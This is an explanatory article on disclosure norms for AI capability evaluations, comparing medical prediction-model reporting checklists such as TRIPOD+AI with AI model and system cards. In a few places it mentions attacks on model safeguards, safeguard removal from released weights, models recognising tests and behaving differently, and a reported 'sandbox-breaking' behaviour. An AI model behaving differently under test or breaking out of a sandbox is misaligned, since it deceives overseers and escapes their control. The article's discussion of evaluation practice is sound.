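# Disclosure norms for AI capability evaluations and for releasing model code and weights

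## What can be disclosed about a model or an evaluation, and who needs it?

Disclosure norms for AI are shared expectations about what people who build or test a model should tell others about their methods and results, and which materials (test questions, code, the model itself) they should share. Some of these norms appear in journal policies and reporting checklists, some in companies' own rules, and a few now in law. They matter because most public claims about AI models, from "it can spot a tumour" to "it cannot help anyone build a weapon", are based on tests that the reader never saw.

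### How people build and test models

A predictive model estimates an outcome for a new case, such as the chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. To build one, researchers take records of past patients whose outcomes they know, choose the measurements to use (age, blood pressure, smoking) and fit a formula. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

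Here *p* is the estimated probability, the *x*'s are the patient's measurements, and the *b*'s are numbers that the fitting procedure sets so that *p* is high for the people who had heart attacks and low for the rest. The researchers then test the formula on patients whose records were not used in the fitting, ideally from another hospital. They check whether it ranks patients in the right order, and whether about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill.

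A large language model is a formula with billions of fitted numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing (pretraining), then adjust the same weights so that it behaves like a useful assistant (post-training). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this sequence and the "snapshots" the company saves along the way. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. "The model" in a test result can therefore mean any of these versions. Even a careful document can be unclear about which one it means. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, and in another as having none.

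Testing a language model takes more components than testing a model that predicts a single outcome. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Software called a harness presents the items to the model and manages its tools, its context (the text available to it) and the number of attempts it gets. A grader then scores the answers. The grader may be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or another language model.

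Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, more computing power or extra training. It is the main reason low scores are hard to interpret. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, point out that a weak result may reflect a weak model, weak elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to get around. High scores can be inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

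### What a developer or tester can release

The things that people can disclose come apart fairly cleanly, and releasing one does not commit anyone to releasing the next.

| Released item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Written method | Understand what the claim means and judge whether the test fits it |
| Results | Compare models; with item-by-item scores, recompute averages and margins of error |
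| Test items and answers | Judge whether the questions measure what they should; put them to another model |
| Run logs (the record of prompts, answers and tool use) | Check the grading and see why the model failed or succeeded |
| Evaluation code (harness, grading program, instructions to graders) | Rescore the logs; repeat the test on any model within reach |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model; with data and enough computing power, train a similar one |
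| Training data | Search for contamination, and for groups or topics that the data barely cover |
| Weights | Run the model privately, test it without asking the developer, and modify it |

Most checks require more than one kind of disclosure. Recomputing a score requires the logs and the scoring rule. Repeating the test requires the test items, the evaluation code and access to the same version of the model, though not necessarily its weights. A paid online interface is often enough, for as long as the developer keeps that version running.

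A written description of the method takes the least effort to publish, but it is also the most prone to error. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because the description of a test called BenchCAD included a grading change that had not yet been made for the runs behind the published scores. An outsider with only the text had little chance of catching the mistake, but one with the evaluation code or logs might have caught it.

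For a small predictive model, the distinctions in the table nearly disappear. A journal article can print the coefficients of a logistic regression on one line, and a reader who also knows how the researchers coded each measurement has the whole working model. No description of a language model, however long, comes close to providing that, so people who want to run one independently need the weights.

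The terms "open-weight" and "open-source" differ in what a developer must release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training code and data are public. An open-source model, in the sense used for ordinary software, must also come with the materials someone else would need to rebuild it, under a licence that lets them use and change it. For a language model, this means the training code and at least a detailed account of the training data, though people still disagree about how much of the data itself a developer must publish. Many writers call a model open-source when only its weights are public. Downloadable weights are more like a finished program than like its source code, except that further training can alter them quite easily.

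A developer can release a model's weights while disclosing little about its evaluations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary of a model's evaluations and fills it in for three existing models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen card lists eleven capability benchmarks, six of them without a metric, and its fields for safety evaluations and outside risk assessments are empty. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its weights secret but publishes hundreds of pages of test results.

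### Reproducibility and replication

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, code and model. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or an independent set-up. These definitions are close to those of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, as described in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023).

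Other authors reverse the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability", as *Reproducible Workflow* (2020) notes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, used the reversed meanings for some years. It awarded badges to papers that shared code and data, and took its definitions from an international vocabulary for physical measurement. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) points out that this vocabulary doesn't define "replicability". The ACM later swapped its two terms to match wider scientific use, and *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) treats the 2020 version of the ACM's definitions as the standard. Readers of older computing papers should check which meaning is intended.

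The two checks catch different faults. Rerunning a test with the original materials exposes bugs, arithmetic errors and misreported settings, but it doesn't correct for contamination. If the test items leaked into the training data, everyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. A test with fresh items would give a lower score. Because language model software usually chooses words with some randomness, "the same result" can only mean the same within a margin.

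McCaslin and colleagues also concede that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the tests may use model versions, supporting software or questions that are private. Readers may therefore be able to judge an evaluation from its report without being able to repeat it.

### From the model card to the model report

Most of this information is carried in documents that descend from a proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggested that every released model should come with a record of one to two pages. The group had seen commercial systems fail in ways that buyers could not have foreseen. In one case, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who later helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on historically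 marginalized groups.

Their model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses are the central section and report performance separately by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with sex. The paper includes example cards for a model that detects smiling faces and a model that detects toxic comments. Both models are closer to the heart-attack formula than to a chatbot, and Mitchell and colleagues liken the card to TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline for predictive models.

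"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques". Under its proposal, a developer who cannot describe the training data in full should still provide a minimum of information, such as how the data are distributed across the relevant groups and conditions.

AI companies kept the idea but made the documents much longer. They call them "model cards", "system cards" or "safety cards" ("model report" covers them all). According to a review on the forum LessWrong, *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, Anthropic's June 2026 report is 319 pages long. It covers weapons-related abilities, hacking, the model's behaviour when it acts on its own, and capability benchmarks, which take up more than fifty pages. Some thirty pages are about "model welfare", meaning whether the model's own circumstances might matter morally. Length has not increased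 steadily, since the contents list of the September report on the 5.1 models ends at page 210.

Length is a poor guide to how much a developer has disclosed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what Anthropic left out in June: the number of parameters (in effect, of weights), the architecture, and the training data and methods. The 319-page report names broad categories of training data and describes the company's web crawler, but it doesn't give the kind of distribution that Mitchell and colleagues set as a minimum in their two-page template. Training data is the only subject on which the report and the template can be compared directly. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the newest report's summary of training and earlier ones.

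Nearly all the growth has been in testing, where the old template gives little guidance. Dhar and colleagues observe that it does not specify how to link each ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric used to score it, and that it has no dedicated section for safety evaluations. Related formats do not fill the gap, because datasheets document datasets, FactSheets document commercial AI services, and BenchmarkCards document benchmarks. Language model developers have had to improvise, and their reports are hard to compare.

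### Readers, and the reasons to hold back

Mitchell and colleagues named seven groups of readers, including people who might be hurt by a model's errors. For today's language models, five groups cover most cases.

Customers need to know how the product behaves, which may differ from how the underlying model scored. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the public version of Anthropic's November 2026 model blocks a request about hacking or biology, the company serves an answer from an older model instead. A biologist who chose the product for its benchmark results would want to know this. Other researchers want the test items, code and logs so they can find faults and build on the work.

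Outside evaluators need access to the model more than they need documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested that November model before release, as did Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For the September models, Anthropic gave some external testers versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both. Regulators need enough information to tell whether a developer has met its obligations, and may receive material that nobody else sees. The general public mostly needs a plain conclusion and some reason to trust it, which is usually that a competent outsider has checked it.

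*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks; and developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Its default is to "maximize transparency", but it lists three things to consider withholding: datasets with safety-critical content, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test sets that could end up in training data.

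In each exception, the material an outsider would need to check the work is also what does the damage. A test of weapons knowledge may contain correct, detailed answers about making weapons. Such answers are an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A reader could use a complete log of a successful attack on a model's safeguards to repeat the attack. Releasing weights allows the most thorough independent testing, but it also lets anyone try to remove the safeguards. Publishing ordinary test questions endangers only the test, since the questions may end up in training data. Some publishers mark their files with a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps to detect the file in training data, but ISED considers it difficult to keep any public material out.

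Some of these harms are harder to repair than others. If contamination ruins a benchmark, its makers can write new questions, though this takes work. But nobody can recall a weapons protocol or a set of weights once strangers have copied it. This is a reason for more caution with hazardous material than with ordinary test items, even though both are often called "sensitive details".

Developers differ in how openly they release their models. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, while the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two models are hardly equivalent, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model that can find flaws for Firefox's maintainers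 could also find them for an attacker.

Commercial secrecy is a different kind of reason to withhold information, because it protects the developer's lead over competitors, whether or not it also helps safety. Mitchell and colleagues explicitly allowed for it, but ISED's list of things to withhold does not include it. Unless the developer states its reason, an outsider who finds a gap in a model report usually cannot tell whether the omission protects the public, the test or the company.

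## What do reporting checklists for predictive models ask for, and do they work?

Medical researchers have used reporting checklists for predictive models for more than a decade. Journals publish thousands of new clinical prediction models every year. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 731 studies presented a model for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course. To use such a model, a doctor needs to know which patients' data it was built on, exactly what it predicts, and how to calculate the prediction. Articles often leave out at least one of these.

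The main checklist is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). The first version, from 2015, mostly covered regression models, like the heart-attack formula above. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a version that also covers more flexible machine learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, which can rarely be written as an equation that fits on a page.

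The group began with 65 candidate items and asked statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and others to rate them in an online survey, which 170 people completed in the first round and 200 in the second. Items generally needed 70% support to go forward. An item on patient and public involvement got 69%, but the organisers took it to the final meeting anyway, and it is now item 19. The checklist therefore reflects what experts agree readers need. The group relied on literature reviews and votes, not on experiments showing which items make a difference.

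### The 27 items of TRIPOD+AI

The 27 items break down into 52 sub-items, grouped like the parts of a journal article.

| Items | Part of the article | What the authors should state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Title and abstract | Whether the study develops or evaluates a model, for which patients and which outcome |
| 3–4 | Introduction | Who would use the model and for what decision; known health inequalities; the study's aims |
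| 5–17 | Methods | Data sources and dates, participants, outcome, predictors, sample size, missing data, model building, performance measures, fairness, ethical approval |
| 18 | Open science | Funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, registration, data, code |
| 19 | Patient and public involvement | What part patients or the public played, or that they played none |
| 20–24 | Results | Numbers of participants and outcomes, the full model, its performance, any later changes to it |
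| 25–27 | Discussion | Interpretation, limitations, what using the model in practice would take |

Some sub-items apply only to studies that develop a model and others only to studies that evaluate one. If authors don't know something, or it isn't relevant to their study, they should say so. Collins and colleagues also recommend that authors submit the completed checklist with a page or line number for each item, so that editors and reviewers can find the answers.

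TRIPOD+AI states that its checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool". A team can meet every item and still have built a bad model. Readers who want to judge the work itself can use PROBAST, a companion tool that assesses the risk of bias.

The open-science items have six parts. Item 18a covers who funded the study and their role in it, and 18b covers the authors' conflicts of interest. Under 18c, authors say where to find the protocol (the plan for the study) or state that there isn't one. Under 18d, they give the study's entry in a public register or state that they didn't register it. Item 18e covers the data, and 18f covers the code.

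The wording of item 18f is "Provide details of the availability of the analytical code". Though people often describe the item as if it called for code sharing, it requires only a statement about the code, so an article that contains the truthful sentence "Our analysis code is not available" has fully met it.

The accompanying notes, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), favour release more strongly. They define analytical code as everything needed, in principle, to reproduce all the reported results, including the data-cleaning code, and they ask for the location, the licence and the versions of the software. Item 7, on preparing the data, says that all data-cleaning code "should be made available". The notes ask authors who can't share data to explain why, and warn against "platitudes" such as offering data on reasonable request without saying what counts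 as reasonable, but they don't ask authors to explain why they withhold code.

Item 22 covers the model itself, as distinct from the analysis code, which shows how the researchers cleaned the data, fitted the model and tested it. Researchers should provide whatever an outsider needs to calculate a prediction for a new patient, whether that is a formula, a program or an online interface. Here too, a company may keep its model proprietary, but the authors then have to say so and state how others can get access and on what conditions.

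### One hospital model, reported twice

An invented example shows why these items matter. Suppose a hospital group builds a machine-learning model to warn staff which newly admitted patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 48 hours. In an article, the group claims that the model, trained and tested on 12,400 admissions, reaches a c statistic of 0.91.

The c statistic measures how well a model ranks patients. Take one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, both at random. Leaving ties aside, *c* is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the one who fell ill:

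$$c = P(\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j \mid i \text{ developed sepsis},\ j \text{ did not})$$

A score of 0.91 sounds excellent, since tossing a coin scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares a vague version of the article with one that reports the decisive items in full.

| Item | Vague report | Full report | What the reader can now work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9b, predictors | "Vital signs, blood tests and medication" | "Medication includes any antibiotic given in the first 48 hours" | Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect infection, so the model is partly copying their diagnosis. At admission, when staff need the warning, the information doesn't exist yet. |
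| 11, missing data | "We excluded incomplete records" | "We excluded 7,600 of 20,000 admissions that had no lactate test" | Doctors order this test mainly for patients who look very ill. The result may not hold for everyone else. |
| 12a, use of the data | "We kept 20% for testing" | "We split the data by admission; the 12,400 admissions came from 9,100 people" | Some people are in both the training data and the test data, so the test is partly a memory test. |
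| 13, class imbalance | Nothing | "We duplicated the sepsis cases in training and did not readjust the output" | The model learned from data in which sepsis was far too common, so its risk estimates will run high. |
| 23a, performance | "c = 0.91" | "c = 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.94), from 124 sepsis cases. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk near 30%, 24 developed sepsis" | The true risk in that group was 12%. A ward that treats everyone above 25% will treat many people who don't need it. |
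| 18f, code | Nothing | "The code is in a public repository, with a list of software versions" | Anyone with access to the data can split it by patient and see how far the score falls. |
| 22, full model | Nothing | "The model is proprietary; hospitals may apply to test it" | No outsider can check the model without the owner's consent. |

Both versions describe the same model, with the same faults. A competent reviewer who saw only the vague report would find little to object to, but one who saw the full report would probably reject the paper, or at least ask the authors to redo the analysis. This is also why authors may be reluctant to report fully.

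The antibiotics and the repeat patients are examples of data leakage, in which a model receives information during development or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Leakage makes test results look better than they should. The notes to TRIPOD+AI address it in several places. For instance, they say that researchers should measure predictors no later than the moment when staff would use the model, and they ask authors to confirm that no individual is in both the training data and the test data. But the word "leakage" appears only in the notes, not in the 27 items, and a team that doesn't know it has a leak will confirm in good faith that there is none.

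### Checklists for other fields and for language models

*REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for any science that uses machine learning, from political science to biology. It has 32 questions with guidelines, and one of its modules covers leakage. Its developers intend it to supplement each field's norms, and they want researchers to use it from the planning stage onwards. It is therefore partly a guide to doing the study properly, whereas TRIPOD+AI prescribes only what to report. Referees can use it to find a paper's shortcomings, and journals can require it for submission.

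Computer scientists took up the same problem at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG* recounts that the 2019 conference used "The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist", drawn up by Joelle Pineau and colleagues. The organisers combined it with a policy of expecting authors to release the code for accepted papers, and with a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. The conference later made a longer paper checklist part of every submission. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and justify their answer. As with item 18f, "no" is an acceptable answer on code for most papers.

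The TRIPOD+AI group held its final meeting in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Collins and colleagues say they did not consider language models, though they think many of the principles carry over. A separate checklist for language models, TRIPOD-LLM, followed in 2025, according to Varol's *TRIPOD+AI ve TRIPOD-LLM Rehberlerine Uyum*, a Turkish guide to both checklists. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Some apply only to particular tasks, so researchers studying a chatbot that answers patients' questions do not have to report all the same items as those studying a tool that summarises records.

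*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* is a narrower checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical text. Its developers drew on a review of 216 publications, 211 of which cited no reporting standard. The studies often failed to document their prompts, the model version and how they evaluated the output, which are the kinds of gaps these checklists are meant to fill. Older checklists did not need to cover prompts or versions, because a fitted regression formula has no prompt and nobody silently updates it between the study and its publication. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests mentioned earlier, is a similar kind of checklist.

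The newest TRIPOD checklist, TRIPOD-Code, has not been written yet. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) describe how they will develop it in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*. They note that little guidance exists on what makes shared code usable. The checklist should cover the other software the code depends on, the licence, whether the code is modular and tested, and how its authors will archive it. They plan five stages: a review of current practice, a survey of at least 200 people, a consensus meeting, the writing of the checklist, and its promotion.

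Pollard and colleagues treat sharing a model as separate from sharing code, because a complex model's trained weights are often files that researchers have to manage apart from the code. They also recommend that authors who must keep patient records private supply demonstration or synthetic data, so that others can at least see the code work.

### Do authors report more when a checklist exists?

Checklists could lead to more complete reports, reproducible results, and correct results. Defenders and critics of checklists often conflate these effects. There is plenty of evidence on completeness, less on reproducibility, and almost none on correctness.

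*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) audited 152 studies, found by screening a random sample of search results from the medical database PubMed for 2018 and 2019. Two reviewers scored each study against the 2015 version of the TRIPOD checklist. The median study reported 38.7% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 13% to 65%.

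The omissions matter more than the average. Nearly all the studies (98%) described where their data came from. But only 6 of the 116 studies that should have specified their model did so in full, and only 31 of 152 explained how to use the model to make a prediction for a new patient. About 70% reported how well the model ranked patients, while 12.5% reported calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happened. In the invented example, a study that reported ranking but not calibration would publish the flattering 0.91 and omit that a predicted risk of 30% meant an actual risk of 12%.

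An item counted only if the article met every part of it, so an article that gave three of the four required details on missing data scored zero on that item. This strict scoring lowers the percentages, which makes 38.7% a poor measure of how much of the required information the articles reported.

The 152 studies also provide little evidence about whether TRIPOD works, because only 5 reported following it. A before-and-after comparison is more useful. Andaur Navarro and colleagues describe an earlier study of regression models in seven leading general medical journals, which found 74% adherence before TRIPOD came out and 76% after. That is a small increase, though these journals had less room to improve because their adherence was already high. In a different sample of 146 studies, published across 37 clinical fields in 2014, adherence was 44%.

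Audits using TRIPOD+AI have begun to appear, but most of them can't show its effect either. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies that appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed. Conventional models met 38.1% of the TRIPOD items, and machine-learning models met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items. The newer checklist requires more, so the ten-point gap doesn't prove that people who use machine learning write worse reports.

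*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared abstracts about AI prediction models in orthopaedic surgery from the 18 months before and the 18 months after the guideline's publication in April 2024, checking four of its items for abstracts. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, no abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave performance estimates with confidence intervals, a share that did not rise after the guideline came out, and authors reported the number of participants less often than before. Eighteen months is a short time for this kind of change, since many of the later papers must already have been in preparation in April 2024. Still, the result is not encouraging, because an abstract is the easiest part of an article to fix.

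Other reviews report much higher figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients. In *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, median adherence to a 20-item version of TRIPOD was 77%. These figures can't be read as a trend, because the reviewers worked in different specialties, used different lists and gave different amounts of credit for partial answers. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system partly to make such comparisons possible.

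In the hospitalisation review, nine studies stated that they had followed TRIPOD, and they scored between 16 and 19 out of 20, mostly well above the median of about 15. The checklist may have helped them, but conscientious authors are also the most likely to look for a checklist, so this comparison can't show whether it did.

### Can outsiders get the code, and does it run?

The best figures on code sharing come from the first stage of TRIPOD-Code, reported in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026). Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues collected every PubMed article that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI up to August 2025, and kept the 3,967 that they could download freely and that developed, updated or tested a prediction model. They then used a language model to search these articles for statements about code. Two people labelled 500 of the articles by hand as a check, and the language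 model found the right repository link 92.3% of the time.

By this count, 482 articles (12.2%) shared code. The true figure may be lower, because the team counted, without verifying them, 75 articles that put their code in an appendix and 27 that used a hosting service its software couldn't read. It confirmed a working repository containing source code for 380 articles (9.6%). Another 38 links did not lead to usable code, typically because the repository was private or the address was mistyped. Code sharing is probably less common in the wider field, since these articles all cite a reporting guideline.

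Articles that cite TRIPOD+AI share code more often. In 2025, 30 of 101 of them did so (29.7%), compared with 42 of 356 that cited only the old TRIPOD (11.8%). The gap is 18 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 27. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The new checklist has an item on code and the old one didn't, which may partly explain the gap, but Sounack and colleagues point out that the two groups may also differ in the kind of study and the journal.

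Another reason for doubt is that authors who still cited the old checklist in 2025 were presumably less attentive to reporting standards in general, since it had been obsolete for months and Collins and colleagues had asked people to stop using it. Still, 356 articles cited it, more than three times as many as cited the new one, which shows how slowly a guideline spreads even among people who have heard of its predecessor.

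The review also examined the 380 repositories. Four in five had a README file, which should explain what the code is for. Only 37.6% listed the other software the code needs, and 21.6% gave version requirements. Without these, code that worked in 2021 may fail or give different numbers today, because the packages it relies on have changed. Of the 286 repositories whose code used random numbers, 64.3% fixed the seed, the starting value that makes a random sequence repeat exactly. Automated tests appeared in 3.9% of repositories. About 82 of the original 3,967 articles, or 2%, had a repository that gave version requirements.

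Sounack and colleagues did not run any of the code, but they cite a study that tried to run Jupyter notebooks (files that mix code, text and results) linked to biomedical articles. Only 5.3% of the notebooks ran from start to finish. Notebooks are often used for rough work, so they may not be a fair sample of research code. A notebook can also run to the end without reproducing the published numbers. In another study they cite, reviewers examined articles accepted at a medical imaging conference and judged that 22% had a public repository good enough to repeat the work.

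NeurIPS is the clearest case of authors sharing more code after an organiser asked for it. According to the report by Pineau and colleagues on the 2019 programme, fewer than half of the accepted papers in 2018 came with code, and about three-quarters did after the new policy, which did not strictly require it. Sharing code was already becoming normal in the field, so the policy may not explain all of the increase from one year to the next. The figures also don't show how many of the results someone else could reproduce.

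### Are the results more likely to be right?

A complete report can describe a bad study. In the hospitalisation review, the median study met 77% of reporting items, but of the 106 studies the reviewers assessed for bias, they rated 68 as high risk. None of the audits described above measured whether studies that followed a checklist contained fewer errors.

Leakage is common and can overturn a finding. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature and found that researchers had documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. These are only the cases that somebody looked for and found, so the count doesn't show what share of all papers has leakage.

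They then looked more closely at civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so each set contained information from the other. Two more had reused that team's filled-in data. The fourth had included predictors that were stand-ins for the outcome, much like the antibiotics in the sepsis example. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

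None of this would have come out if the original authors had not shared their data and code. Most readers would have accepted a sentence in the methods section such as "we imputed missing values", which would have concealed the fault. Openness led to a more correct result here, but only because two outsiders did the work, and only after the papers had passed peer review. Most published models will never be checked this closely.

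Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the checklists and model cards of the time did not address leakage, and they suspect that this is one reason it is so widespread. They propose "model info sheets", which guide researchers through testing for each type of leakage. The notes to TRIPOD+AI, written later, ask authors to confirm that they filled in missing values separately for the training and test data, the step that went wrong in the civil-war papers. An author who reads that line in time might catch the error, but no one has measured this benefit yet.

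### Box-ticking, and what journals can do about it

The standard complaint about checklists is that authors fill them in the night before submission, writing "yes" or a page number in each row, and change nothing about the study. Some data support this. Of the 53 COVID-19 studies, 16 said they adhered to TRIPOD and only 7 attached a completed checklist. REFORMS acknowledges that another set of standards "might seem burdensome", but argues that reproducibility failures keep appearing across fields and will probably get worse without intervention.

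One possible explanation for incomplete reporting is that journals have done little to make researchers follow the checklists. Collins and colleagues call on editors to enforce the checklist during submission and peer review, but few seem to have enforced its predecessor, TRIPOD. Only 4 of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in a journal that even recommended TRIPOD. Far more, 44 of the 53, appeared in journals with a policy on sharing data or code, but those policies evidently did not lead to complete reporting.

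Some journals have firmer rules. According to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*, all journals published by JMIR have officially adopted that checklist, which merges the better earlier ones. *npj Digital Medicine* reserves the right to reject a manuscript if important code is unavailable. In the review by Sounack and colleagues, 57% of its articles shared code. The figure was 71% for *Nature Communications* and 53% for two PLOS journals, and all of these journals give authors guidance on code. Of the 71 journals with more than ten articles in the review, 17 had none that shared code.

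These samples are small (14 articles for *Nature Communications*), and such journals attract authors with a background in computing, who might share code wherever they published. Still, a rule that can block publication is a more plausible influence on authors than a sentence in the instructions. But Sounack and colleagues found that journals with more code did not necessarily have better code, as one would expect if authors do only enough to satisfy the editor. Some of these researchers disclose a stake in the outcome, since they led the writing of TRIPOD+AI or edit journals in the field.

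The other reply is automated checking, which has only recently become realistic. No editor has time to open every repository, but Sounack and colleagues used a language model to check 380 of them. On a test set of 35 that two people had also examined, the model agreed with them perfectly on whether a README, a licence and tests were present, but its score dropped to 0.71 out of 1 on whether the documentation was adequate. A journal could run such a check on every submission and ask authors for whatever is missing before a human reviews the paper.

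Software is most reliable at checking the things that are easiest to fake. About 80% of the repositories had a README, but only 52% had one that described what the code was for and what it should produce. A check that looked only for the file would therefore have passed more than a quarter of the repositories despite their lacking that description. A harder test would be to run the code on sample data and compare the output with what the authors say it should be, but only 37% of the repositories contained any data.

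## Which of these norms carry over to capability evaluations?

TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists took shape around studies in which a team fits a model for one purpose and tests it on the records of real patients. Capability evaluations differ from those studies in six ways that affect what people should disclose:

- A hospital cares how a predictive model does on typical patients. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for the most that a model can do, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.
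- The score depends on elicitation, so the same weights can produce many different scores.
- The developer can change or withdraw the model after the test.
- The tester is often the company that sells the model.
- Public test items can enter the training data of the next model.
- A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A regression formula can't.

### Purpose and intended use

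TRIPOD+AI asks authors to name the decision their model would inform. Evaluators should likewise name the decision a test would inform, and none of the six differences is a reason not to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to write down, before they run anything, why they are testing and exactly which ability they mean to measure.

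The right score depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone who wants an AI agent to handle refunds needs to know how reliably it does so, which an average can hide. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks each time. If the failures are consistent, the agent's owner can keep it away from those tasks, but if they vary, the owner can't rely on it for any task. In an evaluation of weapons capabilities, the best attempt may matter more than how consistent the failures are.

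Stating the model's *intended use* is less helpful, though it has some use for ordinary customers. No developer intends a chatbot to help with nerve agents, so the statement omits the kind of use that a dangerous-capability evaluation tests for. Readers need a description of the feared misuse: who the attacker is, what they already know, and which step the model might help with. McCaslin and colleagues make this "threat model" the first item in STREAM.

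### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers register a study by depositing a dated plan before they see any results. TRIPOD+AI only requires authors to say whether they did so. For full credit, STREAM similarly requires a model report to state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether the developer had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. The International Network calls registration best practice. In the demanding version it describes, evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model.

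For a developer testing its next model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, a useful plan would contain at least the following.

| What the developer writes down before testing | What this would prevent |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model it will test, with and without safeguards | Reporting the score of an earlier, weaker version |
| The test items, and which of them it will keep back for the final score | Dropping the items on which the model did alarmingly well, or tuning prompts on the items that produce the final score |
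| The tools, number of attempts, computing budget and minimum hours of elicitation | Stopping as soon as the score looks reassuring |
| How it will score refusals, unreadable answers and crashed runs | Counting a refusal as a lack of ability |
| Which statistics it will report, such as the mean and the best run | Choosing the gentler figure afterwards |
| The scores that would make it add safeguards or delay the release | Moving the threshold after seeing the result |
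| How it will record departures from the plan | Presenting an improvised analysis as the planned one |

Capability evaluations differ most from medicine in the elicitation row. A medical researcher can fix the whole analysis in advance, but an evaluator looking for a model's upper limit can't fix the prompts, because most of the work is finding better ones. The plan can only set a minimum level of effort and keep some items out of tuning. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It considers tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

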